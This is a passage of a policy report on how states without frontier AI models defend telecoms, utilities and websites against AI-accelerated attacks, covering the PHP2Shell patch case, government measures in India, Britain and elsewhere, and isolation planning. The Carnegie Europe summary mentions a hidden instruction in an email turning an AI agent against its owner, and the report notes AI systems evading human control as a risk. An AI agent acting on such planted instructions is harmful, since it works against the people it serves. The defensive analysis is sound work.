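|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 14 days | 30 days | 15 |
| Country B | None | 90 days | 89 |
| Country B with A's early notice | 14 days | 90 days | 75 |
| Country B with A's patching | None | 30 days | 29 |

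Country B is exposed for 74 days longer than Country A. Early notice would cut 14 of those days, and monthly patching would cut 60. In this formula, a day of earlier notice reduces exposure as much as a day of faster patching, so patching matters more here only because a slow operator has more days to cut.

For a well-run operator the order reverses, and early notice matters more. A phone company that can patch its routers in three days is exposed for two days without early notice, which would remove that exposure entirely. Notice matters even more when attackers find the flaw before it is published. If they have an exploit ten days before publication, the company is exposed for 13 days, and for the first ten its engineers have no patch to install. Getting the patch 14 days before publication again reduces the exposure to zero.

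If urgent flaws arrive once or twice a month, as they now do at T-Mobile, an operator that patches four times a year will have at least one unpatched for most of the year. It needs an emergency procedure as well as a regular patching schedule.

### PHP2Shell

The best-documented recent example concerns PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the language's first outside audit in years. While fixing another fault, a developer noticed a weakness in how PHP behaves when memory runs out. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and every repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs. The security team, which worked by consensus, stopped and restarted work for months, a delay the Foundation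 calls a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could use the weakness to run code on a server without an account. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. This suggests that attackers with good tools could have found it at about the same time. The maintainers finished the repair, which changed 390 files, on 18 October (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*).

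The largest web hosts were due to get the PHP fix first, and everyone else on Thursday 22 October. That Tuesday, an anonymous post, screenshots of an exploit tool and a short video appeared online, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team moved the release forward a day, to Wednesday. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow* that the team also announced the release time in advance and urged all users to prepare. Even an operator with no inside contacts therefore had about a day's warning.

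Operators outside the embargo also had to sort good advice from bad. The workaround repeated most often online applied only to the other of the two flaws. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that the maintainers recommended first. An engineer in Accra who followed the rumours would have been right to worry but might have changed the wrong setting.

Attackers may also have had a head start. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The supplier Chainguard sent its customers the fixes before the embargo ended, citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. Early release protects a supplier's own customers but lets attackers study the patch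 before everyone else receives it.

No wave of break-ins followed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts against the company's sensors by 28 October, from 414 internet addresses. Two succeeded, both from the same address. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, partly credits the private distribution of fixes, but also says defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote in the second week that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the operators that heard last would have had much less time to patch.

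A ministry whose website was hosted by one of the big international providers could get the fix before publication without doing anything, but one that ran its own server, perhaps to keep its data in the country, had to install it itself. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on release day operators were still checking if their systems used PHP at all, looking for a source of the fixed version and trying to confirm that the update had worked. A government that moves services home to escape foreign control may therefore need to get its own hosting agency included when fixes are shared early under embargo.

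Many servers had no official fix to install. The day before the release, the scanning company Modat found 4.4 million PHP services reachable from the internet. About 79 per cent of those with a known version ran one that the PHP team no longer supports (Modat, *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Some of these may still have received fixes from Linux distributors, which often maintain old versions. PHP also runs in old routers and office appliances, though Sanabria considers those low risk as long as outsiders can't reach them.

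Patching in October did not fully protect operators either. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release and was not fixed until 19 November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). For nearly four weeks, operators had no fix for it, whether or not they had access to frontier models. The November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

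### The people who write the fixes

PHP's security depends on a small group of volunteers and contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by one of them, explains that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. Between 1 July and the October release, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team group and check reports, but a person works on every patch.

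A shortage of maintainers means everyone waits longer for patches, including countries that rely on other people's fixes. More searching for vulnerabilities can lengthen the wait. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it offered members $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. That money would pay for far more searching than repairing unless members also contributed their own engineers.

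A government without a frontier model can help ease this shortage by paying for engineers, and their repairs will reach its own servers along with everyone else's. German public money paid for the audit that first uncovered the PHP weakness, and IAPS cites another German programme that pays researchers for finding flaws and maintainers for fixing them. The PHP Foundation says several people could work full time on the October repair only because of its funding.

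### Whether flaws run out

More searching for flaws would eventually make everyone safer if programs ran out of them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined this possibility in 2019, and Murphy and Stone summarise their argument. Extra searching favours attackers when both sides invest little, because attackers will probably find flaws that the defender has missed. It favours the defender once both sides invest heavily, because an unchanging program has a limited number of flaws and a thorough defender can find nearly all of them.

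Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. On average, attackers can use 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws against an operator that installs every fix, and 20 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2) against one that installs only half.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws, operator installs every fix | Usable flaws, operator installs half |
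|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10.0 |

An operator that installs every fix faces the most danger when attackers and defenders each find half of the flaws. After that, the danger falls almost to nothing as both sides find more. But an operator that installs half of the fixes or fewer faces more and more danger as models on both sides improve. So a dependent state can't assume that it will be safe if it just waits for others to fix the world's software.

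Real searches are not independent, as the two reports on 11 August suggest. If both sides use similar models and find the same flaws, an operator that installs every fix does better than in the table, but one that installs half still leaves half of the discovered flaws open.

New features and some repairs also add flaws to programs, as PHP's incomplete fix did. Seven more critical flaws in a month suggest that flaws aren't running out, though they could also mean that better-equipped researchers are clearing a backlog. To find out which, researchers would have to search the same code repeatedly.

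In the 2017 article that Woodward and Rogoyski draw on, Slayton rejected the common belief that attack is always cheaper than defense. She estimated that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably cost its makers much more than it cost Iran.

Once a maker has published a patch, operators that are slow to install it are at a particular cost disadvantage to attackers. Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 turning the patch into an exploit that works on 1,000 unpatched waterworks, or $5 per target. Each waterworks has to pay for its own testing, shutdown and engineer. AI can cut the attacker's $5,000 to very little, but it reduces the cost of the shutdown less. A browser maker, by contrast, can pay once to repair hundreds of millions of copies.

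Murphy and Stone object that theories of this kind assume defenders spend more when the danger rises. They coined the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that don't. These organisations had some reason to neglect security while skilled attackers were scarce, because most would never be attacked. Murphy and Stone expect many to invest only after serious damage.

Evidence from one dependent state already gives that prediction some support. According to IAPS, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government bodies in early 2026. In under two months, the attacker got into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. Before AI, one person could hardly have attacked so many organisations so quickly, so being one of many poorly defended targets no longer offers much protection.

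### Weak mathematics

In December 2026 governments learned of a problem that no ordinary patch can fix. On 2 December three US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). A ministry with only these two notices could not tell how quickly to act.

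Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, Johnson (2026) read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is near.

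In 2024, before the new weaknesses became public, the US standards agency NIST published encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, which anyone can adopt. Other governments therefore know which standards to adopt, but not which systems to change first. A phone operator, for example, uses cryptography to check that software updates are genuine, to protect links between its sites and to verify engineers' logins. If only one of these uses relies on a weak algorithm, an operator that knew which one could replace that algorithm first.

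Secrecy protects that operator too, since criminals don't know where to look either. But they know there are weaknesses to find, and both companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The US government's early knowledge is more awkward for other countries. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it could use the same discovery for both. There is no public evidence that it has used these weaknesses, but other governments can't check, and without the dates of discovery they can't work out how long a head start the US government had.

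Installation will take far longer than with PHP. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to change their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Even these companies, which are among the richest in software, need months. A waterworks may own controllers that can't run the new algorithms and would have to be replaced. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of network traffic, intruders can also copy that traffic now and read it once they learn how, even if the country has changed its systems by then.

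### Data that would settle it

For websites, some of the necessary data already exist. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts the PHP servers in each country still running affected versions, and is updated hourly. With similar records for twenty serious flaws, a researcher could calculate how long each country takes to patch half of its servers, and then nine tenths. Foreign fixes protect dependent states about as well as they protect Americans if those states reach those levels a few days after the United States, but not if they lag by months. The researcher would have to allow for Linux distributors, which may repair an old version without changing its number.

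To measure the value of early notice, a researcher could compare later break-ins at hosts that received the October fix before the public did with those at hosts of similar size and quality that had to wait. The PHP team knows which hosts got the fix early. Almost nobody managed to exploit PHP2Shell, so the study would need to cover several embargoes to show much.

Internet scans miss most telecom cores and pump controllers, so a regulator could ask the operators of these systems to record four dates for each serious flaw: when they heard of it, when a patch for their model came out, when they installed the patch, and when they first saw an attempt to exploit the flaw. After a year, the regulator would know whether its operators lose the most time waiting for notice of flaws, for manufacturers' patches, or for their own maintenance crews.

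Software that only one country uses has no such public record, but a government could estimate how many flaws its customs platform contains, for example, by giving two separate teams the source code and the same frontier model. Suppose the first team finds 40 serious flaws, the second finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. If the searches were independent, the platform would have about 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100 serious flaws, of which the teams have found 70. The real total is probably higher, because teams using the same model tend to find the same flaws. After fixing those 70, the government could repeat the search with a newer model. A much shorter list would suggest that occasional access to a frontier model is enough for this platform, while another long one would mean that the government needs access every year.

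## What governments have done

Searching a national customs platform for vulnerabilities every year takes an AI model, money and an agency that can order repairs. Governments of countries without frontier models have been trying to get all three since April 2026. Most have published advice and several have obtained some form of model access, but few have completed any measure that required a new law or institution.

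### The first weeks

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its advisory on frontier models on 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The advisory was for organisations in general and covered how they could plan ahead.

India's government began with the banks. On 24 April state broadcaster News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reported that the two ministers had met the commercial banks to discuss how attackers use new models to weaponise software flaws. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. On 26 April India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued a "high-severity" advisory for a wider audience that named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The next day the central bank sent every commercial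 bank an advisory on AI-accelerated threats. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026) describes a second central bank advisory, for payment companies that are not banks.

Financial regulators also moved quickly at the international level. In mid-May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies. A Chatham House article that mentions the briefing describes most of the world as shut out of the models altogether.

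Ministers may have focused on banks for reasons other than how much danger they were in. A central bank already supervises every bank, can quickly write to all of them and can penalise those that ignore it. In many countries nobody has comparable authority over waterworks, which may answer to hundreds of town councils. The banking industry also had an early view of what the model could do, because JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Glasswing.

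In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. All its members except the United States depend on other countries for frontier models. British and New Zealand guidance recommends preparing with ordinary security measures that keep intruders out and contain those who get in. Operators can take all these measures without a frontier model, so the advice is as useful in Ghana as in New Zealand, provided that Ghanaian operators have staff with the time to follow it.

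### India

India was among the countries that reportedly joined Anthropic's programme at the start of June. According to *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026), Indian agencies used the company's latest models only briefly before the US order cut them off. On 13 July, two weeks after Washington withdrew the order, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, was still negotiating with US authorities and Anthropic for access to Mythos. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) described US export restrictions as still the main obstacle.

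Meanwhile CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff searched for flaws using other models, which had an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. That estimate is plausible as a rough guide. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write browser exploits, two models on public sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 67 and 72 per cent of Mythos Preview's score respectively. But these ratios don't show what share of the flaws in Indian software a weaker model would miss, and the flaws it misses may include the most dangerous ones.

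CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in early November. *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Free Press Journal, 2026) cited ministry sources who said CERT-In would send material to the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The agency is starting with limited data in an isolated environment. This caution makes sense because the foreign developer may keep records of what its model finds. But CERT-In handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025, and at this pace it may take a long time to reach the software that runs India's phone networks and ports.

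India's Telecom Cyber Security Rules of November 2024 require every operator to follow the government's security directions and appoint a chief security officer who answers to the board. The officer must be an Indian citizen living in India, according to the Department of Telecom's *Telecom Cyber Security*. Operators must also audit their networks every year and whenever they make a major change, and bring in an outside auditor once every three years. The government has set up a monitoring centre and an incident response team for the sector.

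An amendment in October 2025 suggests that the department was worried about fraud. It created a way to check who holds a mobile number and to screen second-hand phones, because Indians use their numbers to identify themselves to banks and online shops. None of this was a response to Mythos, which Anthropic announced six months later.

By November 2026 India's telecom department had held three or four rounds of talks with Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL about AI-assisted attacks. A senior official told Business Standard that the companies' systems were "pretty robust" and that no operator had had an untoward incident (*Telecom ministry, carriers working on preventing AI-led cyber attacks*, 2026). That assurance may not rule out an intrusion, since Salt Typhoon was inside American phone companies in early 2024, before its presence was public. Airtel's own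 talks with its equipment suppliers may do more to protect its network, because the suppliers can change the equipment's code.

Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister in India, gave parliament the fullest official account of the danger on 30 July. He listed automated reconnaissance, faster exploitation of flaws, stolen credentials and convincing fraud in many languages, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). These dangers apply to almost any organisation that uses computers. Prasada also reported that 1,470 people from 345 organisations, an average of about four from each, had taken part in cyber exercises, and that the government had issued guidance to equipment makers on AI-accelerated vulnerabilities.

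CERT-In's advisories are formally only guidance, but companies that ignore them take some risk. The Indian law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that in enforcement matters the agency has required organisations to show that they had followed relevant advisories, and that draft rules for online intermediaries would give such documents more force. India may therefore be tightening its requirements without passing a law. On 4 November the agency added guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems that government bodies and companies use.

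India's more ambitious plans are unfinished. In early July officials told Aryan that the government was likely to set up a unified command for AI threats under the IT ministry, with legal powers from a new AI law. They expected the time to react to an attack to shrink drastically within months. The command did not exist then, and the ministry was still preparing the law. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

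The telecom regulator, TRAI, has moved faster, but its draft guidelines mostly address a different problem, phone companies' own use of AI. Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) reports that TRAI published the draft on 30 October and took comments until 27 November. Phone companies would need an AI policy approved by their board and a safety committee, and would have to report serious AI incidents. These rules would help if an operator's own AI system cut off customers, but would do less about an outside agent attacking the telecom core. IT ministry sources still supported TRAI's approach because a regulator can be strict with critical infrastructure, whereas strict rules from the ministry would affect every business in the country.

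### The United Kingdom

Britain has had the best-documented access to frontier models of any dependent state. After the White House dropped its request to hold new models back from British testers, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation. It also announced that two pilot projects using frontier models had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This is the clearest case so far of a dependent state using its access to fix vulnerabilities, though the count gives little indication of how many an attacker could have used.

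The government's largest plan is Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents for defence. Anne Keast-Butler, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described a blueprint for it in May and expected it to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, gave more detail on 7 July, the same day as an industry pledge, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). Some agents would play the attacker and others the defender. They would start by finding flaws and threats, and later fix them automatically. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes the aim as a sovereign capability, for which the NCSC wants help from frontier developers, universities and infrastructure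 operators. If the agents run on an American company's models, the US government could still interrupt them.

A critic quoted by IT Brief UK objected that the July plan had no timeline or budget, and that parts of it depended on research nobody had yet done. A study for the government had found that the routers between office networks and industrial equipment often go unpatched because neither the office team nor the plant team considers them its own. An AI agent can't fix equipment that the operator doesn't know about, and this is hard to solve with a better model because somebody first has to walk round the site and list the equipment.

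Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported that Britain budgeted £60 million in October for Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to search for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. AISI gets a further £120 million. The Treasury did not say when the tools would be running or how far they would act without human supervision, so water companies should not count on Cyber Shield's protection yet.

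The same package's support for domestic industry includes £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, another £60 million for buying research from them and £18 million for a chip design academy. Britain had already promised, in January 2025, to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, mainly to support research and economic growth. Those computers could run an open-weight model for the electricity grid in an emergency, but only if somebody reserves capacity and practises switching to it.

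Legal changes are less advanced. The October announcement says ministers will "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. The announcement lists AI systems that evade human control among the dangers. Officials are also considering how operators could report near misses, and the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. For now, much of what the UK Government asks of companies is voluntary, including making security a board responsibility, joining the NCSC's free warning service and requiring suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate.

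British officials cite infrastructure as a reason more plainly than most. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gave the agency's forecast of AI-powered attacks by 2028 and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. On 9 December, CNA's *UK launches cybersecurity plan as AI risks grow* (2026) reported another national plan amid ransomware attacks on businesses and public services.

### The European Union

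The European Commission obtained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the spring, and still had it when ENISA lost Mythos in June.

EU law covers much of the infrastructure at risk. The 2022 NIS2 directive requires operators in energy, transport, water and telecoms to manage cyber risks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's 2026 cybersecurity package focuses on insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside.

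*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Europe paper, argues that these laws suit ordinary software better than AI agents. A regulator can test ordinary software before it goes on sale because it will behave much the same afterwards. An agent's behaviour depends on the documents it reads and the tools it can use, so a hidden instruction in an email might make it act against its owner's interests months after approval. The paper recommends that operators limit what agents may do, log their actions, monitor them while they run and be able to suspend them. It also notes that the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, which may include some of the most capable cyber agents.

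They probably understate what the AI Act can do for infrastructure, since it classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running electricity, water or road traffic. An AI office assistant that can read a grid company's maintenance records may fall outside that category, even though an intruder could learn a great deal from it. Better monitoring of AI agents would not have stopped the attack on the Polish wind farms, which exploited more basic weaknesses.

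Csernatoni and Pawlak also identify a gap in funding and support. Utilities, hospitals and town councils have fewer staff and less spare equipment than large companies, and more rules alone won't provide either. Europe has increased defence spending without giving comparable attention to AI for cyber defence. In June the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that lists cybersecurity as one of the main sectors for pioneering frontier AI projects, but adoption and implementation will take years, so an operator in Portugal or Bulgaria that needs help next winter will have to get it elsewhere.

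### Australia, Singapore and Japan

Australia reportedly gained places in Anthropic's programme in June, but its main telecom security reform came earlier, after two incidents at Optus, the country's second-largest phone company. In September 2022 an intruder stole the details of up to 9.8 million customers, and in November 2023 a fault took the network down for most of a day. In November 2024 Parliament moved phone companies' security duties into the main critical infrastructure law and required larger businesses and infrastructure operators to report ransom payments. A year later the government announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise ministers.

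A think tank article in The Strategist recommends bargaining through the American alliance and mentions that new models could expose old systems in power, water and transport, but its advice is not government policy.

In February 2026 Singapore's government disclosed that a hacking group had targeted all four of the country's main telecom operators and broken into parts of their systems. In one case the hackers used a zero-day to get past a firewall. More than 100 defenders from six agencies spent eleven months removing them and closing their entry points. Security companies link the group to China, though Singapore has not named a state. Singapore's April advisory covered how quickly AI models find and exploit flaws, rather than telecoms in particular. In June the country was not publicly known to be part of Anthropic's programme.

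A ransomware attack on a port led Japan to change its economic security law. In July 2023 the attack stopped container operations at Nagoya, the country's busiest port by cargo volume, for more than two days. The law let the government screen important equipment in listed industries, but ports were not on the list until parliament added them in May 2024. In 2025 parliament passed a separate law that lets the authorities monitor some foreign internet traffic and disable attackers' servers, with full operation planned for 2027. Japan was also reportedly among the countries with access to Mythos from June.

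### Costa Rica and Kenya

Costa Rica relied heavily on foreign help to respond to the 2022 ransomware attacks, in which criminals stopped customs and hospital systems. In March 2023 the United States promised $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences, including a central security operations centre. That August, fearing foreign control over phone networks, Costa Rica barred 5G suppliers based in countries outside the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The rule shut out China's Huawei. Both measures came about three years before Mythos. No Latin American country was on the reported list in June, so a Costa Rican agency that wanted Mythos would probably have had to wait for open applications in October.

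Kenya belongs to an international network of governments that share information about AI risks. Chatham House considers the network a useful starting point for coordination, but says it is "not designed for political action". Kenya can receive warnings and test results through the network, but the network has no model to lend and cannot make a developer supply one. Ghana's first entry in the sovereign AI index may help it build skills and computing capacity, but does not show that the country's phone companies have become safer.

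| Government | Access to restricted cyber models | In force or already done | Planned, in draft or incomplete | Dangers behind the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | CERT-In has had Mythos since November | Telecom rules, advisories, exercises | Unified command, AI law, telecom AI guidelines | Faster attacks, fraud, disrupted payments |
| United Kingdom | AISI tests new models | Pilots that helped fix over 1,000 potential flaws | Cyber Shield, changes to the resilience bill | Attacks on essential services, dependence, loss of control |
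| European Union | OpenAI's cyber model for the Commission; ENISA lost Mythos in June | NIS2, parts of the AI Act | Cloud and AI Development Act | Insecure products, foreign suppliers |
| Australia | Reported places since June | Telecom security and ransom-reporting laws | Wider access through alliances, so far a think tank's proposal | Data theft, outages, ransomware |
| Singapore | No reported place in June | Frontier AI advisory, removal of telecom intruders | Ongoing work against state-level intruders | Faster exploitation, intrusion into phone companies |
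| Japan | Reported places since June | Ports added to economic security law | Full powers against attackers' servers in 2027 | Port stoppages, foreign attacks |
| Costa Rica | No reported place in June | 5G supplier restrictions | Security centre with US funding | Ransomware, foreign suppliers |

### What drives the policies

Official explanations are weak evidence of motive. A ministry that wants money for chip design has a strong incentive to mention hospitals, and an intelligence agency won't publish all its concerns about phone networks. The timing of each measure and where the money goes are harder to misrepresent.

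Failures in telecoms and logistics appear to drive the rules for those networks. Japan changed its law ten months after the Nagoya attack, Australia's reform followed two damaging failures at Optus, and Costa Rica sought help after losing its customs platform. All of these measures predate Mythos. Governments didn't need frontier models to justify them because they had already seen the damage from port shutdowns and phone outages.

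Governments responded to Mythos itself with advisories, meetings with banks and negotiations for access, which could begin quickly because they needed no new law. In India the finance minister was meeting banks by late April, while the telecom department's talks with operators became public only in November. The earlier rounds of those talks may have taken place months before, so the government's attention to telecom probably lagged its attention to banks by less than the time between the two news reports.

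Banking risk and telecom risk overlap. Billions of Indian payments travel over mobile networks, which Business Standard gives as one reason the networks are so sensitive. A central bank concerned about payments therefore has an interest in the security of the telecom core, even though it has no authority over the companies that run it.

Fear of dependence best explains why governments want their own models and computers, especially since June. India spent that summer negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic. In a remark accompanying Britain's spending package, a minister said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." That position is close to Woodward and Rogoyski's argument for access agreements and domestic fallbacks. Britain has been clearer about what it will fund than about which foreign models Cyber Shield will use.

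Britain is also spending to build up its own industry. Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre get £130 million, less than 22 per cent of a package worth more than £600 million. The company investment fund, the research purchases and the chip academy get £138 million. Of the Cyber Shield money, £25 million is for a challenge fund open to British AI and security companies. These companies may produce good defences, but a government concerned only with weak infrastructure would probably spend more of the money on replacing old equipment and hiring engineers for small operators.

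The October package did, however, follow a week in which the PHP flaws took government websites across Europe offline, which may have helped ministers win the money. The outages can't have prompted Cyber Shield itself, because GCHQ had announced the blueprint five months earlier.

Weak infrastructure is therefore a motive for AI security policy, particularly in Britain, but it rarely seems to determine what governments do first or where they spend most of the money. The financial system got early attention because its regulators could act at once. Dependence and industrial policy have had more influence on spending. Ports, customs and freight get the least attention in the new programmes. The British announcements single out hospitals and utilities, and India's talks have concentrated on banks and phone companies. Yet the attacks in Nagoya and Costa Rica had already shown that hackers can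 stop trade through ordinary office computers.

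## A defence plan for a country without assured access

Most of the measures that protect a dependent state's networks do not require a frontier model, a new law or permission from Washington. A port, for example, can copy its cargo records to an offline disk every night. Such measures close entry points, limit how far an intruder can get, or shorten the outage after a successful attack, and they work much the same whoever controls the best models. Engineers have good reasons to recommend them, but few people have measured how much they help.

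### Keeping the phones working

A phone company can start by protecting the management interfaces that engineers use to log in to its routers and core. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, advises operators to put these interfaces on a physically separate network, accept logins only from that network, and block management connections between devices. An intruder who takes over a router that carries customers' traffic then can't reach the login page of the next router. Nobody seems to have published break-in rates before and after such a change, but there is good reason to expect it to help, because intruders have spread through phone companies over trusted links.

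Routers that no longer receive patches need replacing, starting with those exposed to the internet. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told a telecom audience in September that incentives to replace ageing equipment were a key, if less "sexy", part of security (Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

A signalling filter blocks harmful SS7 requests by checking incoming requests against the network's own records. Some requests should come only from the operator's own equipment, so the filter drops them if they arrive from abroad. Others should come only from the network a subscriber is visiting, so a foreign operator's request about a phone that was on its home network ten minutes ago is suspicious. According to *SS7*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, operators also share the addresses of known malicious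 senders, which filters can block in real time.

The trade publication Mobile World Live warns that a filter with inaccurate data blocks real calls or lets harmful requests through. AdaptiveMobile (2019), a signalling security company, listed other problems: operators are slow to change the rules and have few people who can investigate attacks, and attackers adapt. Nobody seems to have independently measured how many attacks the filters stop. The filters would not have kept Salt Typhoon out.

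If a phone network fails anyway, its subscribers may be able to use a rival's. *A guide to developing a national emergency roaming framework* (2026), from the UN's telecom agency, ITU, contains model rules for this. Under these rules, the rival has to open its masts in the affected area within two hours of a request, put emergency calls first and charge only its direct costs. It may block video, and it may refuse the request if the extra traffic would harm service to its own customers. The companies test the arrangement every year, and the test may simulate a cyberattack.

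Emergency roaming works best when a storm has destroyed masts. Before a network accepts a rival's customer, it normally checks with the rival's core that the SIM card is valid, which it cannot do if attackers have wiped that core.

This appears to have happened in Ukraine in December 2023, when attackers took down Kyivstar, the country's largest phone company, with 24 million subscribers. Ukraine had introduced national roaming a year earlier to cope with blackouts. It did not work for Kyivstar's customers, probably because the attack had hit the core, according to The Record's *Ukraine's largest telecom operator shut down after cyberattack*. The news site Babel says roaming did not work the following day because it was deliberately blocked to avoid overloading the other networks. Both explanations matter for a country with only two phone companies, because the one still operating may be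 the smaller one.

Japan has planned for a carrier losing its core network. In its emergency-only mode, a phone can reach the police, fire and coast guard services through another carrier's network without the usual check. The emergency services can't see the caller's number or ring back, and the mode works only on phones that support it, which the ITU expected only after spring 2026. Australian phones are already supposed to switch networks for emergency calls, but outages at Optus and Telstra showed that this doesn't always work (The New Daily (2026)). Lebanon's two operators have switched on data roaming between their networks, which the digital rights group SMEX calls necessary but of limited effectiveness.

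A second SIM card avoids the problem, because the rival's core then recognises the user as its own customer. People in Kyiv queued to buy one for about $5. Machines need second cards too. Some of the state-owned PrivatBank's cash machines and card terminals stopped because they contained Kyivstar SIM cards, and air-raid alerts failed in 75 towns and settlements around the capital. ENISA has recommended that governments list the SIM cards inside utilities' machines and the people who have to stay connected. With that list, a government could buy second cards for repair crews, pumping stations and port gates before an attack.

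### Running power and water in isolation

Power and water companies should be able to cut every outside connection and keep working. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months of isolation without losing critical services. The US agency CISA asks US operators to prepare for weeks to months of isolation. According to TechInformed, it tells them to assume in their planning that phone networks, internet links and suppliers may be unreliable and that intruders may already have some access to their operational technology (OT).

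An operator first lists each connection between its OT and anything else, including office computers, contractors' remote access, cloud services and other utilities. It then builds places where staff can cut those connections. In joint guidance with foreign agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an invented electricity company that does this in five steps as the danger grows:

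1. Stop people who work remotely from reaching OT.
2. Stop remote access to OT from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all links between OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links between separate OT systems.
5. Isolate the OT completely.

Managers decide in advance what triggers each step, so a night-shift engineer doesn't have to guess. They also agree with hospitals and other critical customers on how much electricity or water to guarantee them.

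Isolation often fails because of a forgotten dependency. The control room may check passwords against the office directory, store its backups on an office server or set its clocks from the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one or two may miss a shared dependency. It also advises operators to keep a paper copy of the isolation plan.

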